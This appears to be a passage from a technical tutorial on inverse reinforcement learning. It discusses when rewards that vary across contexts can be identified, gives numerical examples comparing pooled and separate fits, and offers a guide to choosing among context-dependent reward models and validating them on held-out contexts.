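If each context reveals only q directions, it provides just enough evidence to determine its own coefficients and none to determine the ingredients. At the junction, this happens even in a model with one ingredient, where the driver always makes the same trade-off between seconds and skids but with a different strength in each context. Each new context adds one equation and one unknown, the strength. Observing each context on both dry and slushy days would fix this by adding a second equation without another unknown.

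The same argument applies to potential shaping. Suppose N demonstrators act under one set of dynamics and their rewards are combinations of q ingredients. The learner can shape each ingredient with its own potential without changing anyone's behaviour, so with n states at least qn free numbers remain, compared with Nn if each reward were fitted separately. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind won't reduce this number, but observing the same people, or people known to share a reward, under several sets of dynamics can. A designer who plans to let the reward vary should therefore avoid changing the demonstrator's goals and the dynamics together, and should collect as many combinations of the two as possible.

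### Choosing among the models

The test for a shared reward comes first. If it shows no conflict between contexts, the shared reward is usually the better choice, even when it is slightly wrong. For example, if the weight on room 2 is 1.2 in context A and 0.8 in B, and the learner sees 200 decisions in each, separate fits have typical errors of 0.30 in A and 0.43 in B. The pooled fit lowers these to 0.28 and 0.36 because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. With 2,000 decisions in each, separate fits are clearly more accurate, with errors of 0.09 and 0.14 against 0.15 and 0.28 for the pooled fit.

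If the test does find a conflict, the choice depends on what the designer has recorded and how many contexts there are:

- **The context is on record and the conflict involves one or two features.** Let only those weights vary, or calibrate those features with direct questions. This adds the fewest unknowns.
- **The context is on record and many weights seem to vary.** Make the weights linear in the context variables, including a constant, if the contexts reveal comfortably more than kd directions in total. If they don't, try a low rank.
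- **There are only a handful of contexts.** Use a baseline with penalised deviations, and treat the baseline as a guess in any new context.
- **The context is not on record.** Use clusters if there are likely to be a few distinct types of demonstrator, and common ingredients if tastes vary continuously and each context reveals more than q directions. A hidden variable with neural networks needs a large collection of demonstrations, and the dynamics must be either the same throughout or known to the learner.

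The last group of models needs at least one demonstration from a new context to infer which reward applies there. A model based on recorded variables doesn't need one, which is a good reason to record who gave each demonstration and under what conditions, even if nobody expects these details to matter.

For any of these models, the designer should choose the number of ingredients or clusters and the strength of any penalty by testing predictions in contexts left out of the fit. Leaving out single trips is too easy a test, because a model with separate weights for every context can predict another trip in a familiar context very well yet give no basis for predicting trips in a new one.
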